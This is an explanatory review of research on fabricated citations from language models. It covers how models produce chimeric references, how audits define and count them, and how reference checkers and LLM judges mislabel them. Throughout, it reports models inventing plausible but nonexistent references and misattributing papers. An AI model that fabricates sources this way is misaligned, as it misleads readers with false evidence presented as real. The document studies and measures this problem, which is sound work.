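# Measuring fabricated citations across scientific disciplines and model generations

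## What a fabricated reference is and how a model comes to write one

A reference is the entry in a paper, report or legal brief that identifies an earlier work the text relies on. Readers use it to find the work and check the claim. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write references, but some of the works they name do not exist. Since 2023, researchers in medicine, law, computer science and other fields have measured how often this happens. Their estimates range from a few hundredths of a percent to over 90%, partly because they differed in what they counted as fabricated and where they looked for fabrications.

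### The parts of a reference

Most references have five parts: authors, title, venue (a journal, conference or publisher), year and identifier. The identifier is usually a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code whose prefix shows who registered the work and whose suffix identifies the work itself. The prefix 10.1145, for example, belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery. Papers on arXiv, a preprint server, have their own arXiv numbers.

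Several databases record these details, but none covers everything. Crossref keeps open records for works whose publishers register DOIs through it. OpenAlex is also open and adds works that have no Crossref DOI. Semantic Scholar is a paper search engine that software can query by title, and PubMed covers biomedicine. Google Scholar is very broad, partly because it creates entries even for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists.

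### Writing from memory

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Without a search tool, the model can't look anything up and relies on what training left in its parameters.

Suppose a user asks a model for references on understanding speech that mixes two languages. Many citation styles begin with a surname, so surnames common in that literature get a high probability. Say the model writes "Zhang". It then generates the co-authors, title, venue and so on down to the DOI, each based on the topic and what it has already written. If the paper is famous and thousands of reference lists in the training data repeat it, one continuation is much more likely than the others at every step, and the reference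 comes out right. If the paper is obscure, several continuations are about equally likely, and the model may combine a surname from one paper with a title phrase from another and a venue from a third. Each part is plausible given the earlier ones, but no step checks whether anyone has published such a paper.

A model that only predicts words will still reproduce a reference exactly if training has made that string of words likely enough, so it seems to need no separate mechanism for copying references. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, suggested that ChatGPT might have one. They argued that if it only predicted words, one might expect all its references to be wrong, yet many were right. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, repeatedly asked 13 models for computer science references and found that valid references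 recurred much more consistently than invalid ones. The most frequent were famous papers, such as those on U-Net and NeRF, two methods for working with images.

Training teaches chat models to decline questions they can't answer, but a familiar name can lead them to answer anyway. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent deep learning researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about a less well-known researcher.

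Models get the format of a fabricated reference right because every reference in the training data shows where the commas and page numbers go, while a particular author list may appear only a handful of times. The rarity of such facts helps explain why models do worse on some topics than others. Walters and Wilder collected 636 references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All of them followed APA style, a format common in the social sciences, and the real and fabricated ones had the same kinds of small formatting errors. Only 2% of the fabricated article references named a journal that does not exist.

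Which facts fail is a question that Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) took up in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They had nine models with downloadable weights write about 108,000 references from memory, on 50 computer science topics and in eight citation styles. They then compared each field with OpenAlex and used a web search to settle doubtful cases. Author names were the worst field in every model. The best performer, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gave these results when asked for 15 references at a time:

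| Field | Correct |
|---|---|
| Authors | 13% |
| Venue | 39% |
| Title | 40% |
| Year | 41% |
| DOI | 54% |
| All fields | 8% |

Correct DOIs must often have appeared with wrong authors. One likely reason for the author errors is that an author list contains several names, and one wrong name can make the list incorrect. Citation style made no measurable difference, but the first two references in a list were clearly more reliable than the rest, as one would expect if a model writes down its best-remembered papers first.

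Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the Qwen model's internal activations to tell correct fields from incorrect ones. Each classifier worked well on its own field and close to chance on the others, so they found no general internal signal that a reference was false. (The fields overlapped more in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B.) They then located small groups of neurons associated with errors in each field. On a smaller sample of topics, multiplying the activity of the title group by four cut title accuracy from 76% to 5%. Across the amplification runs, 99% of outputs were still valid JSON, the format the researchers had specified. Valid JSON is easy to produce, and this is one model in one discipline, but the result is fairly direct evidence that a model can lose factual accuracy and still produce the right format.

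A model may also repeat a false reference from its training data. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, traced one false reference in a 2025 conference paper to an early version of another group's preprint, which contained the same entry. Ansari infers that the model learned the entry in training, but an author copying it by hand would have produced the same match.

### Four definitions and a disputed border

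A *fabricated reference* is a reference to a work that does not exist, whatever the intent. Other writers call it a hallucinated, ghost or phantom citation. A *chimeric reference* is a fabricated reference assembled from parts of real publications, such as a real topic with invented authors. A *metadata error* is a reference to a real, identifiable work with a wrong detail, such as the year, page or identifier. An *unsupported citation* is a reference to a real work that does not support the claim it is cited for.

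Bibliographic records can usually show whether a work exists and whether its details are right, but somebody has to read the cited work to catch an unsupported citation. The audits described so far do not attempt that. Unsupported citations are an old problem. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026), a study of computing education papers, cites a 2021 analysis in the same field which found that authors did not always represent the conclusions of cited papers accurately.

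Most disagreement is about how many details can be wrong before a reference counts as chimeric rather than as a real reference with a metadata error. Walters and Wilder called a work real if they found a match or near-match on both title and authors, so they counted a wrong journal only as an error. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a far stricter rule in *CiteAudit*, a benchmark for reference-checking tools. They label a reference fake if its title, authors, venue, year or identifier conflicts with the record, with some allowance for name variants and for preprints that later appear in a journal. Under this rule, a reference to a real paper is fake if the title is slightly wrong.

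By contrast, Denny and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if it contained verifiably false information and repeated searches found no valid record. Missing authors alone did not count. Of 464 suspicious references, 30 met these criteria. Thirteen matched no real publication, and 17 combined a real title with at least some invented authors.

Ansari's sample shows how a looser definition of fabrication can include metadata errors. The sample is 100 references that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, had flagged in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Ansari classed 66 as entirely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. One of the mixtures cites a real paper called "MuSR" with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference. Most readers could still find the paper from that entry, and the entry fits the definition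 of a metadata error better.

A workable test for an incorrect reference is to check its title and authors together. If they identify one real work, allowing for small mistakes, the reference has a metadata error; otherwise it is fabricated.

### Hard cases

In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, a re-audit of 50 survey papers on language models, İlter (2026) reports a reference to "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling". The entry credits Zhang, Chen and Zhao, places the paper at the EMNLP 2024 conference and gives a DOI with the right prefix for that venue. REPE comes from a real paper, but six other people wrote it (one of them also named Chen), its title begins "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners", and it appeared at a different conference with a different DOI. No paper has the cited title and authors, so the reference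 is chimeric. The genuine acronym and well-formed DOI make it harder to notice.

A citation of Self-Refine, a method for having a model revise its own output, is harder to classify. A paper in the same corpus cites it with the correct arXiv number, but with an invented author list and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. The number leads to a real paper by Madaan and colleagues. İlter calls the reference chimeric, which seems right because it combines a real identifier with false authors and a false title, though one could argue that the number identifies the work and the rest is a metadata error.

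The same corpus contains a similar reference, which gives the correct arXiv number for a paper by Jing and Rahman on faults in power grids but has a different title and the wrong initials. The surnames are correct, and İlter counts the reference as a real work with altered metadata rather than a fabrication, though others could reasonably disagree.

The other two cases come from Xu and colleagues' audit of conference papers. Sixteen papers cite "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", but the actual title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". The researchers traced the wrong title to the cite button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions and reviews. Anyone who searches for the first word and the venue will still find the paper. This is a metadata error, repeated many times, that people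 could have copied without using a language model. Such copying is common. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% admitted to pasting ready-made reference entries without checking them.

The last case is unresolved. A 2024 security paper cites "Detail enhancement analysis based hardware Trojan detection using thermal maps", by Zhao and colleagues, dated 2018. (A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip.) Google Scholar has a record of it, but only because other papers cite it. Xu and colleagues could not find the text. The journal's archive does not contain it, and the volume and page numbers do not fit what the journal published that year. Xu and colleagues suspect that such references may point to internal or restricted papers, but still count this one as a ghost citation. If an internal paper exists, the reference is to a real work with a false venue; otherwise it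 is fabricated. A Google Scholar entry does not prove that a work exists, since enough citations to a non-existent work will create an entry for it.

### Non-existent references before language models

People cited nonexistent works long before ChatGPT. The best-documented example is "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly by Van der Geer and others in 2000, which the publisher Elsevier made up to show authors how to format a reference. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) found 398 articles citing it in Web of Science, a large citation index.

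Nearly 90% of these were conference papers, because conference templates included the sample reference and some authors filled in the template without deleting it. This does not explain every case. Harzing looked at 12 of the most-cited articles involved, and eight cited the sample reference to support a statement on an unrelated subject. Harzing suspected a mix of numbered references, which make such mistakes hard to notice, and faulty typesetting software. A follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), put the count at five hundred.

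Papers contained citation errors before language models came into use, so a reference that matches no publication is not by itself evidence that a model wrote it. Any study of recent papers has to allow for such errors.

### Two kinds of study and two kinds of rate

In a *prompted audit*, researchers ask a model for references and check what comes back. In a *published-paper audit*, they check the reference lists of published or posted papers. Xu and colleagues did both and found a much higher rate of invalid references in the prompted audit. Between 14% and 95% of the references they got from the 13 models were invalid. In 56,381 conference papers, they confirmed 739 invalid references out of 2.2 million, or about 0.03%, and that figure includes some metadata errors.

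These numbers do not contradict each other. In a prompted audit, the references are known to come from a model, but the request is artificial, and Xu and colleagues describe their figures as a controlled baseline that may not reflect real-world prevalence. In an audit of published papers, people wrote most of the references themselves, and authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to remove the bad ones. The fabricated references that remain are harder to attribute to a model. İlter notes that an author working from memory, or a faulty reference manager, could produce some of the same chimeras.

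The choice of denominator matters nearly as much. The *reference-level rate* is the share of checked references that are fabricated, and the *paper-level rate* is the share of checked papers with at least one fabricated reference. İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, a reference-level rate of 0.14%. These were in four of the 50 papers, so the paper-level rate was 8%, more than fifty times as high.

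The gap between the two rates depends on the length of the reference lists and on clustering. If each reference had the same independent chance $p$ of being fabricated, a paper with $n$ references would contain at least one fabrication with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. İlter's 50 papers averaged about 180 checkable references, so roughly 23% of them, or 11 papers, would be expected to contain a fabrication. Only four did, because 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers. For Xu and colleagues' conference papers, with about 39 references each, the same formula gives an expected 1.3% of papers with at least one invalid reference. They found 1.07%, and most of the affected papers had only one.

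## How a reference is checked and how the check goes wrong

Nobody can look up millions of references by hand, so most audits rely on software. A typical checker extracts the references from a document, parses each one into fields, searches databases for it, scores how well the results match and applies a cut-off. People may then review the references that fail. An error at any step can make a real reference count as fabricated, and some errors let a fabricated one through. In two audits from 2026, these errors were larger than the fabrication rate.

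### The steps of a check

Most published papers are PDFs, which record where each character sits on the page rather than which characters form a sentence. Software has to work out the words, columns and entries from the layout. It may drop spaces, keep the hyphen from a title that ran over a line, or mistake a piece of a table for a reference. It may also miss the bibliography, in which case the paper is counted as having no fabricated citations. Prompted audits avoid most of these errors because the model's answer is already text.

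The software then has to find the title, authors, venue and year in each entry. Xu and colleagues used GROBID, an open-source parser for scholarly documents, and had a language model parse the entry again if no search found a match. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a checker that parses references with a language model, and warn that it can extract different fields from the same reference on different runs. That changes the search query and sometimes the verdict.

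A search can miss a real work because no database is complete. In *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for reference checkers, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for 1,119 references, some real and some false. Flagging every reference missing from at least one of the three databases caught 83.5% of the false references but also wrongly flagged 72.9% of the real ones. Flagging only references missing from all three wrongly flagged just 4.9% of the real ones, but it caught only 25.1% of the false ones because many of them used the title of a real paper or one very close to it.

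Searches also fail for technical reasons. During Kim and colleagues' tests, Semantic Scholar rejected their access key on every request. A checker that treats such an error as "no record found" mistakes a service failure for evidence of fabrication. Even a successful search may return a record that differs from a correct reference. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) point out in *CITEANCHOR* that a preprint's year and venue can change on publication. The machine learning conference ICLR (2026) screened its submissions and found that its checker flagged papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated into English.

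Two measures of title similarity are common. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words the titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. The wrong AugMix title and the real one share 10 of their 13 distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is about 0.77.

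A similar title alone is weak evidence that a reference is real. Neralla and colleagues tested their checker on the same 100 NeurIPS references that Ansari classified. All of them were false, but their titles scored an average of 62 out of 100 for similarity to the closest real paper. The author lists rarely matched. The checker combined title, author and journal scores, and labelled 66 references as likely fabricated, 28 as partial matches and 6 as verified. The test included no real references, so it can't measure how often the checker labels real ones as fabricated.

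Xu and colleagues' software compared only titles, so it would have accepted a reference with a real title and invented authors, the most common kind of fabrication in Denny and colleagues' audit. Xu and colleagues therefore probably undercounted the invalid references in conference papers.

A reference is counted as real if its match score is above a set threshold. A high threshold rejects real references with small mistakes, and a low one accepts fabrications that resemble a real paper. Xu and colleagues set theirs at 0.9, which allows roughly one or two wrong words in a long title. Only 0.4% of the references in real papers scored 0.9 or less.

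Removing extraction errors left 2,530 flagged references. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these, each at least twice, and found 1,301 real works, 490 websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 invalid references. ICLR also relied on people for the final decision. At least three looked at each paper with flagged references before the conference rejected it, and authors could appeal.

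Reviewing flagged references removes false alarms but can't catch a fabrication that the software accepted. Xu and colleagues therefore also checked 400 accepted references and found no invalid ones. However, a sample of 400 with no errors is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.75%. Among 2.2 million references, that rate would mean about 16,000 invalid ones, far more than the 739 they found.

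### Ten models and two thresholds

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ran one of the larger prompted audits. Ten models, mostly small or mid-sized, wrote references on 101 topics in four domains: structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. For each topic, one prompt asked for recent advances and another for the most influential papers, and each model answered every prompt three times. Naser's software collected 69,557 references, searched for them in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and gave each a score out of 100:

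$$S = 100\,(0.6\,t + 0.2\,a + 0.2\,y)$$

Here $t$ is the Jaccard similarity of the titles, $a$ is the overlap between the authors' surnames and $y$ is the agreement between the years, each from 0 to 1. Naser calls a match "confirmed" at a score of 80 or above and "probable" from 65 to 79. In the main results, he counts everything below 80 as fabricated, which gives an overall rate of 41.7%.

Under these weights, a reference with a real title, the right year and completely invented authors scores 80, so it counts as real. The wrong AugMix title, with the right authors and year, scores 86. But if the database record has the preprint's year, and a one-year gap counts as a mismatch, the score drops to 66 and the reference counts as fabricated even though the paper is real.

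Naser also gives each model's results at a threshold of 65. Adding up the counts for all ten models gives the bottom row of this table:

| Model | Fabrication rate at 80 | Fabrication rate at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% |

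At the higher threshold, 40,529 references matched a real work, and at the lower one 57,468 did. The 16,939 references that matched only at the lower threshold make up 58% of those the main results count as fabricated.

Most of the probable matches seem to be real. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, search the web for 75 references from each band. It judged all 75 confirmed matches to be real, along with 71 of the 75 probable matches and 8 of the 75 references that scored below 65. Applying these shares to the full counts gives a fabrication rate of about 17%, close to the figure at the lower threshold. The sample is small and no person checked the model's verdicts. Still, the 41.7% rate would be right only if nearly all the probable matches were fabrications.

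Naser kept 80 as the main threshold partly because every confirmed match in the sample was real. That is a good reason to trust the references that passed, but it doesn't justify treating the rest as fabricated.

The threshold affects comparisons too. At 80, the worst model's rate is five times the best one's, and at 65 it is about two and a half times. Kimi K2.5 falls from sixth place to last. The differences between domains, with structural engineering worst, might also change, but Naser reports them only at 80.

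Naser reports an overall fabrication rate of 41.7%, which is lower than the rates for both prompts about recent work (74.1%) and prompts about influential work (55.0%). An average can't be lower than both of its parts. The threshold does not account for this, and Naser does not explain it, but in a further set of prompts the models picked papers from a supplied list. If about a third of the 69,557 references came from those prompts and nearly all were real, the numbers would agree. The fabrication rate for references recalled from memory would then be higher than the overall rate at either threshold.

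### What the prompts can and can't show

Naser concludes that prompting, rather than an intrinsic tendency of the models, causes fabrication. The evidence is a control condition, described as "unprompted", in which the software detected no references in the 3,030 answers the ten models gave.

The control prompt, printed in the appendix, told models, "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references." So the experiment shows that models follow an instruction not to cite. Testing whether they cite spontaneously would require asking the same questions without mentioning references. The control also used a stricter parser, which required at least two signs of a formal reference, such as an author with a year and a journal name, so a passing mention of "Smith (2019)" would not have counted.

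Even a neutral control would not settle the causal claim, because it would show when models write references but not why so many of those references are false.

The main prompt also gave models two instructions that can conflict: "Only cite papers you are confident exist. List at least 8 papers." A model that remembers five papers on a topic can't follow both. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano wrote at most about half as many references as the other models, and they had the two lowest fabrication rates at the main threshold. Naser suggests that they may cite only when confident. That fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the first two references in a list are the most reliable, and it suggests that the minimum of eight pushed rates up. But Xu and colleagues asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time and saw no consistent effect on the rate. Neither study let models decide how many references to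 give, so the effect of having a minimum at all is still unknown.

### How 17.0% became 0.14%

İlter's audit of 50 survey papers on language models, which found 13 fabricated references, corrects an earlier version. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in these papers could not be traced, and took this as evidence of widespread fabrication. A reader then asked how that figure related to the paper's own breakdown of the failures, which attributed 78.5% of them to parsing. İlter re-examined the data and in November published a second version with a rate of 0.14%.

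For the November audit, İlter checked the same papers but used the LaTeX source files that authors upload to arXiv instead of the PDFs used in January. The bibliography in these files is already a list of separate entries. This produced 9,281 references, compared with 5,514 in January. İlter also stopped treating failed searches as evidence against a reference and counted them separately as "not checked".

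İlter identifies four errors in the January version. One was in the search pattern for DOIs. When PDF extraction lost the space after a DOI, the pattern included the words that followed, and the software looked up an identifier that did not exist. Of the 154 references the January version listed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached to the DOI and 33 were missing the end of it.

The extraction step also recovered nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, although the January version reported results for all 50. Those 16 papers contain 3,079 references, a third of the total. The per-paper statistics included each of them with a fabrication rate of zero. İlter could not reproduce these statistics from the saved data, and they had other problems.

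The remaining error was in the length of the study period. The January version gave it as 16 months and argued that the rate had been stable throughout, but the papers span about four and a half months. This error did not affect the 17.0% figure, which came from the DOI pattern and the damaged text.

İlter traced all 939 flagged references back to the source files. The new software automatically confirmed the cited work for 652 of them. Another 42 were real works with a wrong identifier, non-scholarly sources such as web pages, or entries that the software could not check. İlter reviewed another 37 by hand and found no fabrications. The remaining 208 matched no entry in the bibliographies and were probably scraps of tables, captions and broken lines.

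The January audit also missed all 13 fabricated references. Nine were in papers from which it had extracted nothing. The other four were in a paper from which it had extracted text, but none of that text corresponds to them. The text it flagged was mostly damaged, whereas a fabricated reference usually has a complete title and a DOI in the right format.

The November figure also has weaknesses. Before the hand review, the software listed 49 references as candidate fabrications, but these included only five of the 13 fabrications. The other eight had titles close enough to real ones to count as partial matches. A later automatic comparison of author names picked out only two of the nine chimeric references, so İlter found most of the fabrications by reading the entries. The AI model Claude helped prepare the 326 verdicts, and no second person checked them. For 280 of them, İlter relied on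 the record the software had found and on general knowledge rather than a separate search. The software also passed the 8,645 remaining references automatically, without comparing authors. The true rate may well be somewhat above 0.14%, but none of these problems could bring it close to 17%.

### How many flags are correct

How much false alarms distort a rate depends on how common fabrication is. Let $p$ be the share of references that are fabrications. Let $s$ be the check's sensitivity, the share of fabrications that it flags, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of real references that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

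$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The share of a check's flags that are correct depends on how common fabrications are. A good check might have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If one in 1,000 references in published papers is a fabrication, then in 100,000 of them the check would flag 90 of the 100 fabrications and about 500 real references, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. In 100,000 references from a chatbot, 40% of them fabrications, it would flag 36,000 fabrications and 300 real references, so about 99% of its flags would be correct.

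The check flags 36.3% of the chatbot's references, a little below the true rate of 40%. It flags 0.59% of the references in the published papers, nearly six times the true rate.

Xu and colleagues' software produced this contrast. They hand-checked 400 of the chatbot references it had rejected and found that 392 (98%) were invalid. Only 29% of the references it flagged in published papers were invalid. Yet false alarms in the papers were very rare, since the 1,791 real works and non-academic sources it flagged made up about 0.08% of all the references checked.

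A prompted audit can therefore often use the software's verdicts directly, as long as the threshold is sensible. Naser's main threshold of 80 was too high. Based on the GPT-4.1-mini sample, about 30% of the real references scored below it, and about 60% of the references counted as fabricated were real.

Researchers auditing published papers can't rely on the software's flags alone. They can review every flag by hand, subtract the number of false alarms they expect, or count only the rise in unmatched references since before language models were widely used. Subtraction requires a very accurate false-alarm rate. In the example above, assuming a false-alarm rate of 0.4% instead of 0.5% would lead to an estimate that 0.21% of references were fabricated, twice the true figure.

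### A test of five detection tools

The tools available to authors and editors have false-alarm rates far higher than 0.5%. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five of them on 104 references from three documents. They also checked the references by hand and judged that 71 were fine and 33 had problems, including wrong DOIs, wrong venues and works that nobody could find.

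| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problem references. Although nearly a third of the references in this test had problems, no tool was right in much more than half of its flags. If one reference in 1,000 were fabricated, about one in 500 RefChecker flags would be correct at the same error rates.

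Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to poor extraction from PDFs, limited database coverage and restrictions on automated searches. The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document, so the tools could easily rank differently on other papers. HalRef, for instance, is designed for the page format of one family of language-processing conferences. But the false-alarm rates, from 28% to 75%, are much too high to be a sampling accident.

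### Language models as judges

Asking a language model whether a reference is real is much simpler but unreliable. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their audit of conference papers. The models averaged 38% accuracy, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Baidu's ERNIE did best with 56%, but only because it called almost everything invalid, including all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones.

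A result below chance suggests that these references were unusually hard to judge. The invalid ones had looked plausible enough to get past peer review, and some of the valid ones may have come from the 1,301 real works that the software had failed to match. The models also may not have searched for the references. Xu and colleagues switched on web search through a third-party service and caution that this may not have activated the developers' own search tools. Shi and colleagues found that chatbots did not reliably search even when told to.

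Shi and colleagues used a larger test set of 3,356 references from real manuscripts, 467 of which they labelled fake. Tong and colleagues later ran GPT-5.6 Luna on the same set, both without search and inside their own system, CiteAnchor. CiteAnchor searches several databases and compares the fields one by one. The last column below shows the formula applied to each result.

| Checker | Fakes caught | Real references flagged | Correct flags if 1 reference in 1,000 is fake |
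|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no search | 26% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Shi and colleagues' system | 95% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 81% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna was 88.1% accurate, only two percentage points better than calling every reference real, which would score 86.1%. With CiteAnchor, it caught three times as many fakes and raised no more false alarms, so looking references up helps when the system handles the results carefully.

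Results on clean test data can be misleading. Shi and colleagues also built a test set from official bibliographic records, altering some of them to make fakes. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in that set, but it flagged 1,379 of 2,889 real references from manuscripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, flagging 94% of the real references in the constructed set and 26% of those from manuscripts. Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as strongly consistent, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

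More recent models do better, at least on altered records. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the false references and flagged 15.4% of the real ones, while GPT-5.4 caught 76.7% and flagged 22.8%. If 2% of references in submitted papers are false, as Kim and colleagues assume, about 11% of Opus 4.7's flags would be correct. The highest share among the models without search was 16%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which flags few references, real or false. Xu and colleagues and İlter found rates of false references well below 2% in finished papers.

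These error rates are also unstable. Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the real references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, on the same benchmark. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. False alarms are a particular problem for papers published after a model's training data ends, because many models treat unfamiliar papers as fabricated. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025.

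Database access alone did not fix this. When Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up to five lookups per reference, it caught 99% of the false references, but its false-alarm rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1%. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing. The same rule wrongly flagged 72.9% of real references in the three-database test.

All of these scores depend on what counts as fake. Tong and colleagues re-examined the fakes in Shi and colleagues' manuscript set and kept 423 of them. They traced 252 of the 423 to a single real work, and in 185 of those 252, only the authors were wrong. Depending on how wrong the author lists are, some of the 185 are metadata errors rather than fabrications, and a checker that accepts them has made a smaller mistake than its score reflects. When Kim and colleagues stopped counting real works with wrong details as fakes,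 a different checker scored highest.

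## Fabrication rates when models are asked for references, field by field

Most prompted audits cover a single field, usually because specialists are testing a chatbot on their own subject. The first audits appeared in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and tested GPT-3.5 and similar models. Those models are long out of date, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the audits still show how much a fabrication rate depends on how researchers ask for references and check them.

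### A medical audit from prompt to verdict

Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023), in *Learning to Fake It*, took 20 articles published in late 2022 in four leading medical journals and turned each article's aim into a question, such as how the drug haloperidol affects intensive care patients with delirium. In February 2023 they put the questions to ChatGPT and followed each answer with "Do you have references for this?" ChatGPT listed two to seven references each time. The researchers kept at most the first three from each list, 59 in total.

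The researchers had planned to have experts rate how relevant the references were, but they couldn't find the first six articles, so they checked whether the references existed instead. They searched PubMed for the title and authors, then tried the journal's website. They found that 31 of the 42 journal articles and 10 of the 15 web pages did not exist. Both books were real. Overall, 41 of the 59 references (69%) were fabricated. For the haloperidol question, ChatGPT cited "Haloperidol in critically ill patients with delirium: a randomized, placebo-controlled trial", a title ideally suited to the question, but no such paper existed. All but three of the 59 references named an author or organisation that had published on the subject.

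Five of the 11 real articles had major errors, including wrong authors in some cases. Counting all five as fabricated would have raised the rate to 78%. Keeping only the first three references may have lowered the rate, since Chen and colleagues found that models put their most reliable references first. *Artificial Intelligence Hallucinations in Urban Economics*, a small student project by Gutierrez, Lobodzinski and colleagues, reports the same pattern, with the first reference reliable in all 15 trials.

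### Other early audits

Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers, each with at least three references (*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, 2023). Two researchers searched for all 115 references and found that 54 (47%) did not exist. Another 53 cited real works but contained errors, most often in the PubMed number, and the remaining eight were correct.

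Wagner and Ertl-Wagner (2023) asked ChatGPT 88 radiology questions for *Accuracy of Information and References Using ChatGPT-3* and could not find 219 of the 343 references it gave (64%). They read the 124 they did find and judged that only 47 contained enough information to answer the question. *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature* reports a similar rate for migraine prevention, where 66% of 115 references were not real publications. Some of those questions were about drugs that have no role in treating migraine, so there may have been no real study for ChatGPT to cite in their favour.

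Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023) found a much lower rate in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*. They had ChatGPT write 50 research protocols and could not find 28 of the 178 references (16%). Walters and Wilder give the figure as 17%, apparently because they left out ten websites and books. Athaluri and colleagues used a lenient test. They searched separately for the DOI, the reference and the title, and accepted a reference as real if any part of the article turned up. The DOI was wrong in 69 references, but 41 of those cited real papers.

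In psychology, doctoral student Jordan MacDonald asked GPT-3.5 for 50 references in each of six subfields and judged each one by its DOI alone, counting it as fabricated if the DOI did not lead to a real document. Dolan (2024) reports in *ChatGPT hallucinates fake but plausible scientific citations at a staggering rate* that the overall rate was 32%, with 6% in neuropsychology and 60% in the psychology of religion. By a DOI test, Athaluri and colleagues' rate could have been as high as 39%. Some of MacDonald's DOIs led to real articles on completely different topics, so the test can also miss fabrications.

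Suppadungsuk, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature*, asked GPT-3.5 for recent literature on 12 kidney topics. They classed a reference as fabricated only if every element was false, and 192 of 610 references (31%) met that definition. They classed another 40 as incomplete. They also report percentages of fabricated references by topic, from 1% to 18%, but these can't be each topic's fabrication rate because they are all lower than the overall rate.

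*ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations* (Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval, 2024) tested economics with prompts for every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature* classification. More than 30% of GPT-3.5's references did not exist. Buchanan's *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations* reports that the figure for GPT-4 was still over 20%.

The highest early fabrication rate came from Day, a physical geographer who examined references from ChatGPT. Walters and Wilder report that 94% of the 18 references in Day's sample of five papers were fabricated. They also pooled six early audits and found a fabrication rate of 51% across 732 references. Nearly half of those references came from the radiology audit, so the pooled rate is a poor measure of differences between fields.

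### Later audits

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Chatbots in Financial Literature*, Erdem, Hassett and Egriboyun (2024) asked three chatbots for ten journal articles on each of 15 finance topics. They counted a reference as a hallucination if the title, authors, journal or year was wrong. The hallucination rates were 20% for GPT-4o, 21% for o1-preview and 77% for Gemini Advanced.

In December 2024, three radiologists asked six models 120 questions and requested four references with each answer. One of the radiologists then checked all 2,880 references without knowing which model had written them. *Evaluating the reference accuracy of large language models in radiology* (2026) reports fabrication rates of 3.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18.3% for Claude 3 Opus, between 27.7% and 52.9% for three versions of ChatGPT, and 60.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

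Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, checked one GPT-4 reference for each of 201 medical cases. They found 70 correct, 91 incorrect and 40 non-existent.

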